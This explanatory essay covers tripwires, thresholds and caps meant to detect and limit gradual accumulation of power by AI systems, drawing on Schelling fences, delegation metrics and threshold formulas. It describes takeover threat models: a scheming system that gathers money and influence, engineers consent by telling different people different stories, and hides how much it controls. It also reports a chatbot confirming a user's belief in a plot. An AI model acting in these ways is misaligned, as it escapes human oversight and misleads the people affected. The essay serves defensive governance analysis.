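# Tripwires and thresholds against the gradual accumulation of power by AI systems

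## Why power gained in small steps may need an artificial line

A tripwire, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), is a stated level of some measured quantity that, when crossed, triggers a response people chose in advance. Most proposals for AI tripwires concern dangerous abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Tripwires might also guard against a slower danger, in which AI systems gain power through steps that are lawful and individually sensible. Power here means whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of aim, most obviously money. The philosopher Adam Bales uses the word this way in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, following earlier writers.

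A hypothetical freight company buys an AI system to plan its routes. The routes improve, so in the second year the managers let the system book fuel and repairs up to a monthly limit, with a person signing off each batch. By the third year the batches are long and almost always fine, and the person signs without reading them. The system now also drafts the drivers' contracts, ranks job applicants and writes the briefing the board uses to decide whether to open a new depot. The company still owns all its trucks and bank accounts, and no one has broken a law. But the planners who knew how to run the business without the system have left, so the directors would struggle to go against its advice.

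The managers in this story have used delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions that a person used to make. The sign-off has weakened into nominal approval, where someone signs a decision without examining it. The fuel budget has become an AI-controlled resource, which the system directs in practice regardless of who legally owns it.

### With a schemer and without one

The freight company's system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and might deliberately work its way into authority. Bales sets out the argument that a system choosing its actions to promote a goal has reason to gather money and influence, because they are useful for almost any goal. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post about AI systems of intermediate ability, argues that such a system does better to engineer consent than to seize physical power,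 which is riskier and takes more resources than producing words and images. At each step the system would take the action that widens its support and risks the least backlash, and it could tell different people different stories. The post's evidence is the hold that ideologies have had on whole populations. This is good evidence that people can be persuaded, but rather little evidence that an AI system would keep to such a plan for years. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

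Power may also shift to AI systems without any of them scheming to gain it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms, governments and individuals who hand over decisions because AI systems make them faster, more cheaply or better. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not. A government that keeps people in its administration and defence worries about rivals that have automated both. This can happen even if every system does exactly what its instructions require. In the extreme case, politicians still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

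There is no sharp boundary between these versions. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that machine learning, like a competitive economy, can give rise to "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence. Selection would then have the same effect as a plan. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only talk. The system's answers lead its user to stop second-guessing it, which increases its power. This can happen with or without intent.

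A limit on how much an AI system directs applies whether the system is scheming for power or gaining it through drift. A test for hidden motives would miss the drift, because there are no motives to find. The two cases differ in who will try to defeat the limit. A scheming system would hide how much it controls, whereas in the drift the pressure comes from people who profit by delegating more.

### Why gradual growth meets so little resistance

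A coup happens at an identifiable moment. When soldiers surround the parliament, everyone who objects quickly learns that everyone else has seen it too. That shared knowledge matters because resisting alone is dangerous. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the defence of rights against officials as a coordination problem among citizens. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, similarly says that people need a signal to revolt that is so unmistakable that each can count on the others to read it the same way. Gradual growth in power provides no such signal. Each step looks small, and those who object cannot tell how many others do, or which step the others would choose to resist.

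Human power-seekers have shown how well small steps work. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count twenty-five countries where democracy has eroded piece by piece under elected governments since 1990. Only four have recovered their original quality of democracy. Defenders of democracy know what to do about a violent takeover, but they disagree about changes made through legal channels. In 2010, for example, the Turkish government put twenty-six constitutional amendments to voters as one package. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but a few opened the way to packing the courts with loyalists. Many democrats weighed the amendments one by one and voted yes. Capoccia (2026), in *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, calls this pattern a temporal paradox, because the threat is easier to defeat early on, when it is too uncertain to unite people against it, than later, when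 everyone can see it but fewer remedies remain.

The drift of power to AI systems may be harder to resist than an elected strongman's gains, because opponents have nobody to suspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this worry about armed forces, where losses of human control may be too subtle to notice until people have already ceded authority. Capoccia's account offers some hope, though, because institutional tools that exist before the threat appears can act as focal points and speed up the response.

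### Focal points and fences

The idea of a focal point, or Schelling point, comes from puzzles that Schelling gave to people who could not talk to each other and won only if their answers fitted together. In one, two players had to divide $100 by each writing down a claim, and the claims could not add up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 wrote $50. In another, two commanders had to pick the same boundary on a map without consulting. Most people drew it along the river, and the fifteen who didn't produced fourteen different lines. The river works as a boundary because it is conspicuous and each commander knows the other will notice it too, though it need not be fair or good military ground.

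Retreats follow the same logic. A negotiator who falls back from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but one who falls back to 49 leads the other side to expect further concessions. At 50 the negotiator can at least argue, in Schelling's words, "If not here, where?" Differences of kind make better stopping places than differences of degree. Both sides in the Second World War could keep to a rule of no poison gas without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom.

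Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, a Nobel lecture, applied this to nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear bombs with smaller yields than the largest conventional ones, so destructive force no longer separated the two. The boundary between them still held. It was a bright line, a rule so clear that anyone can tell whether someone has crossed it, and each further year of non-use made a first use more momentous. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state in the 1950s, wanted the line gone. Schelling describes how someone with that aim dissolves the barrier on occasions when it hardly matters, so that it will not be in the way when it does. He leaves open how much of the sixty years of non-use was luck. The comparison with AI is also awkward because nobody can overlook a nuclear explosion, while a company's reliance on AI advice rises by degrees,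 and Schelling thought lines were hardest to hold on quantities like that. A line there would need a round number, a published rule or a legal category to make it prominent.

Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses this idea in an argument about slippery slopes. In its example, Gandhi, a pacifist, refuses a million dollars to swallow a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He keeps getting the same offer.

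Suppose the original Gandhi would judge that five pills are safe but six are not. Once he has taken five, the decision about the sixth belongs to a Gandhi at 95 per cent, who cares a little less. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points below himself, the man at 95 agrees to go to 90, and the man at 90 agrees to go to 85. Each step looks acceptable to the man taking it, but after twenty steps, or a hundred pills, he is at zero.

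Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would then give up millions to avoid a negligible change. Alexander's answer is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that a person or group commits in advance to defend. Gandhi swears to stop at five pills. If he does not trust his oath, he gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who is to destroy them if he takes a sixth. A limit of four or six would work nearly as well, but he has to choose one before the pills begin to change him.

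Alexander's general condition for a real slippery slope is that a change affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later changes. Delegation to AI fits this condition well. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that machines will soon supply, so each round of delegation leaves fewer people able to judge the next. They also expect companies that grow rich on AI to use the wealth to shape policy and opinion. Officials who review an AI system may need another AI system to understand it. The freight company's directors are far down Gandhi's slope by year five, when they decide whether to hand over hiring outright, because their information comes from the system and the colleagues who would have objected are gone. A limit set in year one would reflect the judgement of people who could still consult the company's planners.

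A fence also changes what people compare. Alexander gives the example of a player who means to stop a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worthwhile, and at 12:10 so do another ten. If the player settled on midnight earlier in the evening, the choice is between stopping at midnight and playing until dawn, so the player stops. Managers who ask only whether the next task would go better with AI are like the player at 12:10, and they will usually conclude that it would.

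An artificial line also helps groups act together. Alexander imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1 per cent of the population, and a hostile atheist 49 per cent. No sect objects when the government bans a rival. After three bans the remaining believers are down to 48 per cent, and the atheists can ban any religion they like. A shared commitment to oppose any ban would have protected all the sects, even if they disliked one another.

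### What the argument takes for granted

Some first steps do not lead to a slide. Alexander concedes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years with little trouble. Another accepted exception to free speech, the one against shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, has a more troubling origin. A commenter under the essay pointed out that it comes from a US Supreme Court opinion of the First World War era, which upheld the imprisonment of an activist for pamphlets against conscription. American courts have since replaced that opinion's test with a clearer one, so slides can also reverse. Because a fence stops harmless steps along with harmful ones, anyone who proposes one should give some reason to think the slide is likely.

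Even on a real slippery slope, a fence depends on three conditions that hold in the Gandhi story without being stated. First, Gandhi remembers that his limit is five pills. In institutions, managers leave and their successors inherit a limit without the reason for it. Second, Gandhi loses his possessions if he takes a sixth pill. If a company that exceeds its limit on delegation makes money and nobody loses anything, the limit is only a statement of good intentions. Third, the friend who enforces the limit takes no pills. A friend who had taken them might let Gandhi have a sixth. This condition may be the hardest to reproduce, because regulators, auditors and courts face the same pressure to delegate as the firms they watch.

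Pills are also easy to count, but nobody knows at what level of delegation people lose the ability to take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the open research questions. An artificial line only has to sit somewhere before the true danger point. Placing it is still a bet, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to provide extra time more than safety.

### The five parts of a tripwire

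To make a working rule out of a fence, someone has to specify five things. The figures for the freight company are invented.

| Part | Question | Gandhi | Freight company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What do people measure? | Pills swallowed | Share of spending that the AI system directs and no person has examined |
| Level | How much triggers the rule? | More than five | More than 20 per cent |
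| Detector | Who notices the crossing? | The friend | An outside auditor who samples payment records every quarter |
| Response | What follows? | The friend destroys the valuables | The board freezes further delegation, and staff re-examine the system's recent decisions within thirty days |
| Who may change it | Who can alter the other four parts, and how? | Nobody, once the friend holds the valuables | Shareholders, by a two-thirds vote after six months' notice |

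A threshold is a chosen level of some quantity. It becomes a tripwire when crossing it triggers a response chosen in advance. A cap is stricter, because nobody may exceed it without first changing the rule. Weakness in one part can undermine the others. An exact level is useless if no one can observe the quantity, and a prompt alarm is useless if the managers it embarrasses may switch it off. Vague responses deserve particular suspicion, because a rule that says only that the board will "consider appropriate action" brings back the case-by-case judgement that the line was meant to replace.

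### From shutdown tests to limits on power

The word "tripwire" originally had a narrower meaning in this debate. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a way of containing one dangerous machine. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises it, the operators test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. They may add a honey pot, which is bait that tempts a badly motivated system to reveal itself. *Tripwire*, a short 2024 entry by plex and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, also uses the word for an automatic shutdown at signs of misalignment. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) puts more emphasis on ability. It proposes an AI that has its own shutdown as a goal, and whose efforts to reach that goal serve as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

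"Tripwire" has a different meaning in policy. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the word for an ability that could lead to catastrophe and therefore calls for strong, possibly expensive safeguards. Such abilities are the "if" in the if-then commitments that AI companies have published. To qualify, an ability must carry a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. When a model crosses a tripwire, the developer must have the safeguards in place and must delay the model if they are not ready, but the model is not automatically switched off. Karnofsky sketches six such abilities, from advising a non-expert on chemical or biological weapons to automating AI research, and leaves enforcement and accountability to others.

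One of the risk areas Karnofsky surveys comes close to power, since it covers ways AI models could accumulate significant resources without people in the loop. But it still concerns what a model could do, whereas a tripwire on power concerns what AI systems already direct. Either can change without the other. A mediocre model that ten thousand firms trust with their payrolls has much more power than a brilliant one with no access to bank accounts, and it can gain more next year without any improvement in the model.

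Gradual gains in power have to be measured differently from abilities. Developers can test for an ability in the laboratory before release, but power builds up afterwards, in the accounts and habits of the people who use the system, and no single developer sees the total. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes this point about systems that only give advice. A check at launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but later conversations change how much harm an answer can do. Measurement therefore has to continue for as long as the system is in use. The response also differs, because a developer who holds back an unreleased model loses sales, while the freight company would have to take decisions back from a system its daily work already depends on, with few people left who remember how to make them.

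## Choosing what to measure and where to set the line

The freight company's auditor can easily find out how much the AI system spent without anyone looking by sampling the firm's payment records, but nobody keeps such records for a whole economy. A tripwire on the power of AI systems in general needs a quantity that people can observe and that rises early enough to leave time to act. Every candidate so far captures some kinds of power and misses others.

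### Money and decisions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking three economic quantities: the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision.

AI's share of GDP is an attractive measure because it has a stable baseline. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US GDP for more than a century, so a lasting shift towards AI ought to stand out. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI separately from labour and capital. At present, when software takes over an analyst's work, the former salary shows up as profit or software spending. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that AI investment, adoption by firms and data centres' electricity use are recorded in separate statistics, and concludes that no single indicator will do. Even a perfect figure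 would measure production rather than control. An AI adviser whose recommendations a cabinet always accepts would add only its subscription fee to AI's share of GDP, far less than a robot factory that follows its owners' orders. Growth and income statistics would be no better as alarms, because people could grow richer for years while their share of economic decisions shrank.

The share of major decisions made primarily by AI systems comes closer to measuring power, but only the companies themselves could observe it, and they would have to define "major" and "primarily". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that staff at AI companies fill in a short survey whenever they sign off a big decision, such as launching a training run. The survey would ask whether an AI system generated the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, and whether people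 adopted its recommendation without much change. Chan and colleagues rate this as hard to set up and commercially sensitive, and they note that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's part. The question about options is useful because a director who picks one of three plans will honestly report having made the decision, even if an AI system wrote all three and left out a fourth.

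Spending is the easiest to count. Payment systems already record amounts and payees, so banks and auditors could add up AI spending now if firms tagged the payments that an AI system had started. Unsupervised spending is harder to identify, because once people approve payments without really reviewing them, every record still shows the spending as supervised. Spending totals also miss power that an AI system can use without paying anyone, as when the freight company's system ranks job applicants and writes the board's briefing.

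Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a formula that would, in theory, detect nominal approval. It multiplies how many decisions a system makes in a given time, how much each one matters on average, how many places it takes effect in, and the fraction that take effect with no real chance that someone outside the system will reverse them. Suppose people at the freight company truly check nine in ten of the system's decisions, and a year later check only one in ten. The last factor rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so by this measure the system's control has grown ninefold, although its budget and number of decisions have not changed. The paper is purely theoretical and gives no method for scoring how much a decision matters, so two auditors could get different totals for the same system.

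### Inside the AI companies

The survey is one of fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. The table shows five of the others. The gaps in its last column go somewhat beyond those that Chan and colleagues list.

| Metric | Who could collect it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of all research spending | The company's accountants | Whether delegation has changed, since larger training runs also raise the share |
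| List of actions AI systems may take, with the human approval each one needs | Managers, team by team | Approvals that are only nominal |
| How researchers divide their time, according to software that tracks their screens | The company, if staff accept the tracking | How hard people think while they review |
| Defects in AI-produced work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it | The company, from random samples | Defects nobody has found, and influence that involves no mistake |
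| Number and seniority of researchers | Personnel departments, and outsiders roughly, from sites such as LinkedIn | Early automation |

The number of researchers might be the worst measure to put a threshold on, even though outsiders can estimate it. As Chan and colleagues explain, human work can become more valuable just before full automation, when the few tasks that still need people slow down everything else. Headcount could therefore stay level or even rise until quite late, and a tripwire on falling headcount might go off only after most of the delegation had happened.

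The metrics work better in combination, as Chan and colleagues stress. Their example is a rise in AI's role in high-stakes decisions together with a rise in defects. Pairing the list of permissions with defect records would also help detect nominal approval. The list shows which actions need a person's review, and the records show whether the review achieves anything. If reviewed work contains as many defects as comparable unreviewed work, the reviewers are probably approving it without checking it.

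Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build channels for confidential reporting, perhaps of industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company that had delegated far more than the rest.

Another approach is to measure dependence on AI. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) say that AI agents have automated most of a laboratory's research when giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. A tripwire against gradual accumulation of power needs to detect something similar, which is whether people could still take decisions back from AI systems. A company's accounts don't show how much productivity it would lose, so it would have to estimate the loss or measure it by switching the agents off for a while. A freight company, for example,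 could operate for a week without its routing system.

These metrics cover AI laboratories, but most delegation happens elsewhere. Permissions are the easiest part to track elsewhere, since a hospital or a ministry could keep a list of them as easily as a laboratory could. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, advise policymakers to concentrate on a system's permissions and its affordances, meaning the resources and openings through which it can affect the world, because researchers understand too little about which abilities or tendencies inside a model would lead to a loss of control. But they also expect that very advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, and those grants would appear on the list as ordinary human choices.

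### Influence that leaves no ledger

Persuasion is the hardest kind of power to measure. When an AI system changes a manager's mind, the records show only the manager's decision. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this influence comes before other kinds of power, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. If so, it could also change which thresholds people consider reasonable. The claim that cultural influence comes first is plausible but far from settled, because the paper's main precedent is social media recommendation, and researchers still dispute how that affects elections.

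Kulveit and colleagues list cultural and political indicators, including the share of widely consumed content that AI mostly creates, how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Researchers could estimate the first from outside. But all of them measure exposure, which is only loosely tied to influence. For example, someone may read AI-written sports reports every day without forming any new opinions.

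Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure the effect more directly by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower its user. Claude might distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values, such as writing a message to end a relationship. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of conversations.

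Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, the most common of the three severe forms, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, the model confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them, and the user built on each confirmation. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken an action out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message rarely return to tell the chatbot.

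A regulator that based a threshold on numbers like these would have to rely on the provider, because only the provider holds the conversations. In this study, Claude models were also rating conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the exercise. Precision is a bigger problem. The larger model's ratings fell within one step of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is respectable for research, but on a four-step scale one step separates "moderate" from "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise rates.

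The study also measures something narrower than power. It weighs every conversation equally, so a finance minister's counts the same as a teenager's. It analyzes each conversation separately, so it cannot show reliance building up over months. It also does not count deference alone as disempowerment. A minister who repeatedly let an AI system make decisions would probably get a high rating for potential disempowerment. But if the minister understood the facts and the decisions matched the minister's own values, the study would count no actual disempowerment, even though the AI system would in practice control the country's budget.

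Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not establish why. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide. Users rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average when someone had already adopted a false belief, but well below average when someone had acted and regretted it. A tripwire based on complaints might therefore detect actions that users regret, but it would miss false beliefs, because users who adopt them rate the conversations favorably.

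### "Unduly"

Some of the best-known limits on AI don't specify a quantity to measure. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. One of the red lines, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, is "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."

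*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) gives a useful test for such a line. It should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same information would agree on whether someone has crossed it. Two evaluators could both read the rule correctly and still disagree about the freight company in its third year. One might find nothing undue because the directors authorised every step and profits rose, while the other might find a great deal that was undue because batches went unread and the planners had left.

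The words "take actions" are also a problem, because the freight company's system did nothing to gain power. The managers handed it over, so the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear might never cross the line. There is also disagreement over "unduly". *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power grows along with the robot's. On that view, "unduly" could mean "at people's expense", and a regulator would have to measure human power as well as AI power. The paper constructs mathematical measures of human power, but leaves out people's ability to influence other people, which is a large part of politics.

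Other lines in the statement are firmer. Silicon UK reports one against AI systems that autonomously carry out cyber attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and a court could at least start by measuring the losses. Another is that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and whether a copy exists is a matter of fact. But Clymer and colleagues observe that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval, so nominal approval could weaken this line too.

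*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the scientists were seeking international cooperation and presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day. They were not drafting a statute, and a vague word makes agreement easier. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, described "remarkable agreement". Courts also give meaning to vague words, such as "reasonable", one case at a time, but they need disputes to do so, and power that grows through small, welcome steps produces few disputes. Turning the Beijing line into a bright line would require replacing "unduly" with a quantity and a level. For example, a rule might bar any AI system from committing more than a fixed sum each month unless a person has examined the payments. Such a rule would cover much less than the original and would not cover persuasion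 at all.

### How far below the danger to put the line

Once people have chosen a quantity and have some idea of the level, C, at which it becomes dangerous, they have to set the line below C, because the quantity keeps growing while they respond. For gradual power, C is the point beyond which people can no longer take decisions back. The response time, R, runs from when the quantity crosses the line to when the response takes effect, so it includes the time it takes anyone to notice.

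If the quantity stands at L when it crosses the line, and it doubles every d months, then after R months it has doubled R/d times and stands at L × 2^(R/d). That must be no more than C. Rearranging gives the highest safe position for the line:

L ≤ C × 2^(−R/d)

If a response takes 12 months to take effect and the quantity doubles every 6 months, the quantity will double twice in that time, so the line must be set at or below a quarter of C. If the quantity doubles every 3 months, it will double four times, and the line must be set at or below a sixteenth of C.

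| Response time | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.71 × C | C/2 | C/4 |
| 12 months | C/2 | C/4 | C/16 |
| 24 months | C/4 | C/16 | C/256 |

The bottom row is plausible. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend for automated AI research take more than two years to prepare. If the quantity doubles every three months, a line that leaves two years to prepare has to be set at 1/256 of the danger level, and almost everybody who uses AI would cross it. The practical alternative is to prepare the response before anyone crosses the line, so that only the time to carry it out counts towards R.

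Slow measurement also reduces the margin. A quarterly audit can add three months to R, and a year-old statistic can add twelve. If the quantity doubles every three months, the year-old figure may be sixteen times too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

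The freight company's line was at 20 per cent of spending. Suppose the share doubles every six months, the auditor takes up to three months to notice a crossing, and the freeze takes another month. The share will have reached about 32 per cent by then, which may be tolerable. But suppose the business cannot run under a freeze until it has trained new planners, and training takes 18 months. The share could double three times in that period, which is more than enough to take it from 20 per cent to the whole budget.

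The formula assumes steady doubling, but real growth will differ. A share cannot pass 100 per cent, so its growth slows near the top, where the formula is too cautious. The more worrying error comes when growth speeds up. Chan and colleagues describe one way this could happen in AI research, where AI systems produce improvements that lead to better AI systems. A regulator who assumes a six-month doubling time and a one-year response will put the line at C/4. If the doubling time then falls to three months, the quantity will reach 4C by the time the response takes effect. The formula should therefore use the fastest plausible doubling time for d, even if last year's was slower.

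### When nobody knows the danger level

C is unknown for power over a society. Even for armed forces alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for more research to define the danger clearly. The paper expresses hope that time-series forecasting or studies that follow the same institutions for years might detect a loss of control before the worst effects.

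Uncertainty about C matters less than it seems to when growth is fast. Suppose estimates of the dangerous share of spending run from 10 per cent to 80 per cent, a range of three doublings. If the actual share doubles every three months, planning for the lowest estimate instead of the highest brings the response forward by only nine months. If it doubles every two years, the response comes six years earlier, which is a real sacrifice, but slow growth also gives people years to study the question and move the line for good reasons.

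Raman and colleagues recommend similar caution for thresholds on what AI models can do. They would set the line where the increase in risk is "substantial" and leave a margin before it becomes severe. One example they give is a line halfway to a human expert's ability. They also suggest that developers compare the upper end of the measured range with the threshold, and gather more data if the range overlaps it. But if a quantity keeps doubling, a line at half the dangerous level leaves exactly one doubling time, which is enough only if people can respond within it.

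A cautious estimate of C may put the line below the quantity's present level, Q. Rearranging the formula then gives the time left to respond before the quantity reaches C, which is d × log₂(C/Q). If AI systems control 10 per cent of spending, the feared limit is 40 per cent and the doubling time is six months, that time is 12 months. Defenders who need 24 months would have to act faster or slow the growth. Redrawing the line just above today's level would give them no extra time.

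We may be able to learn about C by experiment. If the freight company cannot operate for a week without the routing system, it has probably passed the danger level for routing. If it can, the result applies to this year's staff but is weak evidence about next year's.

### One line, a ladder or a limit on speed

Like a Schelling fence, a single line is easy to remember and rally around. But it depends entirely on one estimate of C, and people will be carrying out the response for the first time when it matters most.

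Setting several thresholds reduces the reliance on any one of them being right. The freight company might tell its shareholders when the unexamined share of spending reaches 5 per cent, bring in an outside auditor at 10 and freeze delegation at 20. Early responses can cause little disruption, and they give staff practice. The time between thresholds also shows how fast the share is doubling, which is an input to the formula. Clymer and colleagues favour something like this for AI laboratories, with controls that tighten as automation increases.

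Ladders fail in two ways. First, the measured quantity can pass new rungs faster than reviews can be completed. If rungs are one doubling apart and the quantity doubles every three months, it will pass two more rungs during a six-month review. Second, each rung that people pass without disaster makes the next seem normal, as in the Gandhi thought experiment. Raman and colleagues write that a developer who compares each new AI model only with those already available can accept a little more risk with every release, without limit. A ladder therefore needs a fixed starting point for comparison, and its final rung still has to satisfy the formula.

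A limit on growth doesn't require a fixed threshold. Shu and Wei propose that an AI system's authority to expand its own permissions and capacity should grow no faster than a fixed rate unless someone outside approves. This would catch a sudden jump even if it stayed far below any fixed threshold. But it would allow slow growth to continue indefinitely, and a quantity that rises by the same small amount each month will eventually reach any level. Shu and Wei present a theorem that AI control stays below human control under three conditions: AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources, and limited growth. The limit on growth cannot support that conclusion by itself, so the conclusion must depend mainly on the two prohibitions.

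Limits on annual percentage growth also allow large increases to build up over time. A share of spending that grows by 10 per cent a year doubles roughly every seven years, and rises from 5 per cent to 40 per cent in about twenty-two. Such limits are also harsh on small users. A firm that goes from one delegated task to three has tripled its delegation, so a rule would need to exempt firms below some minimum.

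A growth limit works better alongside a line. After C, the doubling time is the most uncertain number in the formula, and a growth limit sets a minimum for it. If a rule keeps the doubling time at 24 months or longer and the response takes 12 months, the line can be set at 0.71 × C. Without the rule, and with a doubling time of six months, the line would have to be set at C/4. Companies would have to accept a slower rise in exchange for a higher line, and some might prefer that.

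### False alarms and misses

A low threshold triggers frequent alarms. Imagine 1,000 firms, ten of which have delegated so much to AI systems that they could not recover. An audit catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the others, so the regulator receives 108 alarms, 99 of them false. Even a sound audit produces mostly false alarms when real cases are this rare. After fifty of them, the regulator may stop reading closely. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf". They argue that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people will raise the alarm over lesser events and the public will come to doubt the danger altogether.

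How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful, responding is worthwhile at any chance above 1 per cent. For the loss of human control over an economy, M is enormous, which seems to justify setting the line very low.

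Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument for advanced AI preparedness. Harm from too little preparation would be vivid, and people would know whom to blame. Harm from too much is diffuse and includes compliance costs that favour large incumbents over start-ups, defensive tools that may never be built, and research that nobody begins. Nobody can count inventions that never happened, so planners tend to leave them out of F. And an argument from catastrophe, pushed far enough, can justify almost any amount of caution. Both points are right, and they matter more for choosing the response than for placing the line. A low line can acceptably go off often if it triggers a week's inspection, which has a small F, but not if it halts a firm's operations. Measurement error adds a band around any line, which Anthropic has called a "zone of ambiguity" when writing of its own thresholds,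 and a first response with a small F is a sensible way to deal with cases inside it.

### Whether a crossing should settle anything

Some researchers doubt that a threshold should trigger a set response at all. Sarma and colleagues make this case most fully, advising against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that were meant to last for years and gained consumers very quickly, but none of these events changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying thresholds in advance, disputes over what crossing one means, and the fact that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They conclude that indicators should give officials a shared vocabulary and inform their continuing judgement. Clymer and colleagues similarly call their own thresholds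 "communication tools, not triggers for action".

The objection to relying on judgement is that it shifts over time. The officials who interpret the next crossed threshold will have grown used to the last one, and may by then rely on AI systems for their briefings. The history that Sarma and colleagues cite can also be read differently. When AI systems passed examinations, nothing followed because nobody had attached a response to a pass. That history is therefore poor evidence about milestones that do have commitments attached.

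Still, the objection is reasonable when applied to detailed responses, because a rule written in 2026 that orders a particular technical fix in 2029 will probably order the wrong one. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as the point at which AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Under the definition used here, that is a tripwire with reassessment as its response. The disagreement is then about how much to decide in advance. For gradual accumulation of power, it seems wise to require a review, set its deadline and specify what stays frozen until it ends, but leave the remedy to the reviewers.

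Those people will need judgement of their own, which may be hard to find. Large language models did the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' review, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The researchers disclosed this at the front of the review. If they hadn't, a policymaker who took its advice to trust human judgement could not have known how much of that advice a machine had written.

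## Caps on what AI systems may own, spend or command

A cap requires less judgement than a review because it stops growth at a stated level. Existing laws and proposals limit what an AI system may own, how much money or computing power it may use, or which posts it may hold. The table applies each cap to the freight company.

| Cap | Rule | What the system could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Title | It may own no trucks, accounts or shares | Decide how the company uses its trucks and accounts |
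| Spending | It may commit no more than $5,000 a week | Rank job applicants and write the board's briefing |
| Office | It may not be a director or manager | Draft the decisions that directors and managers sign |

### Ohio's House Bill 469

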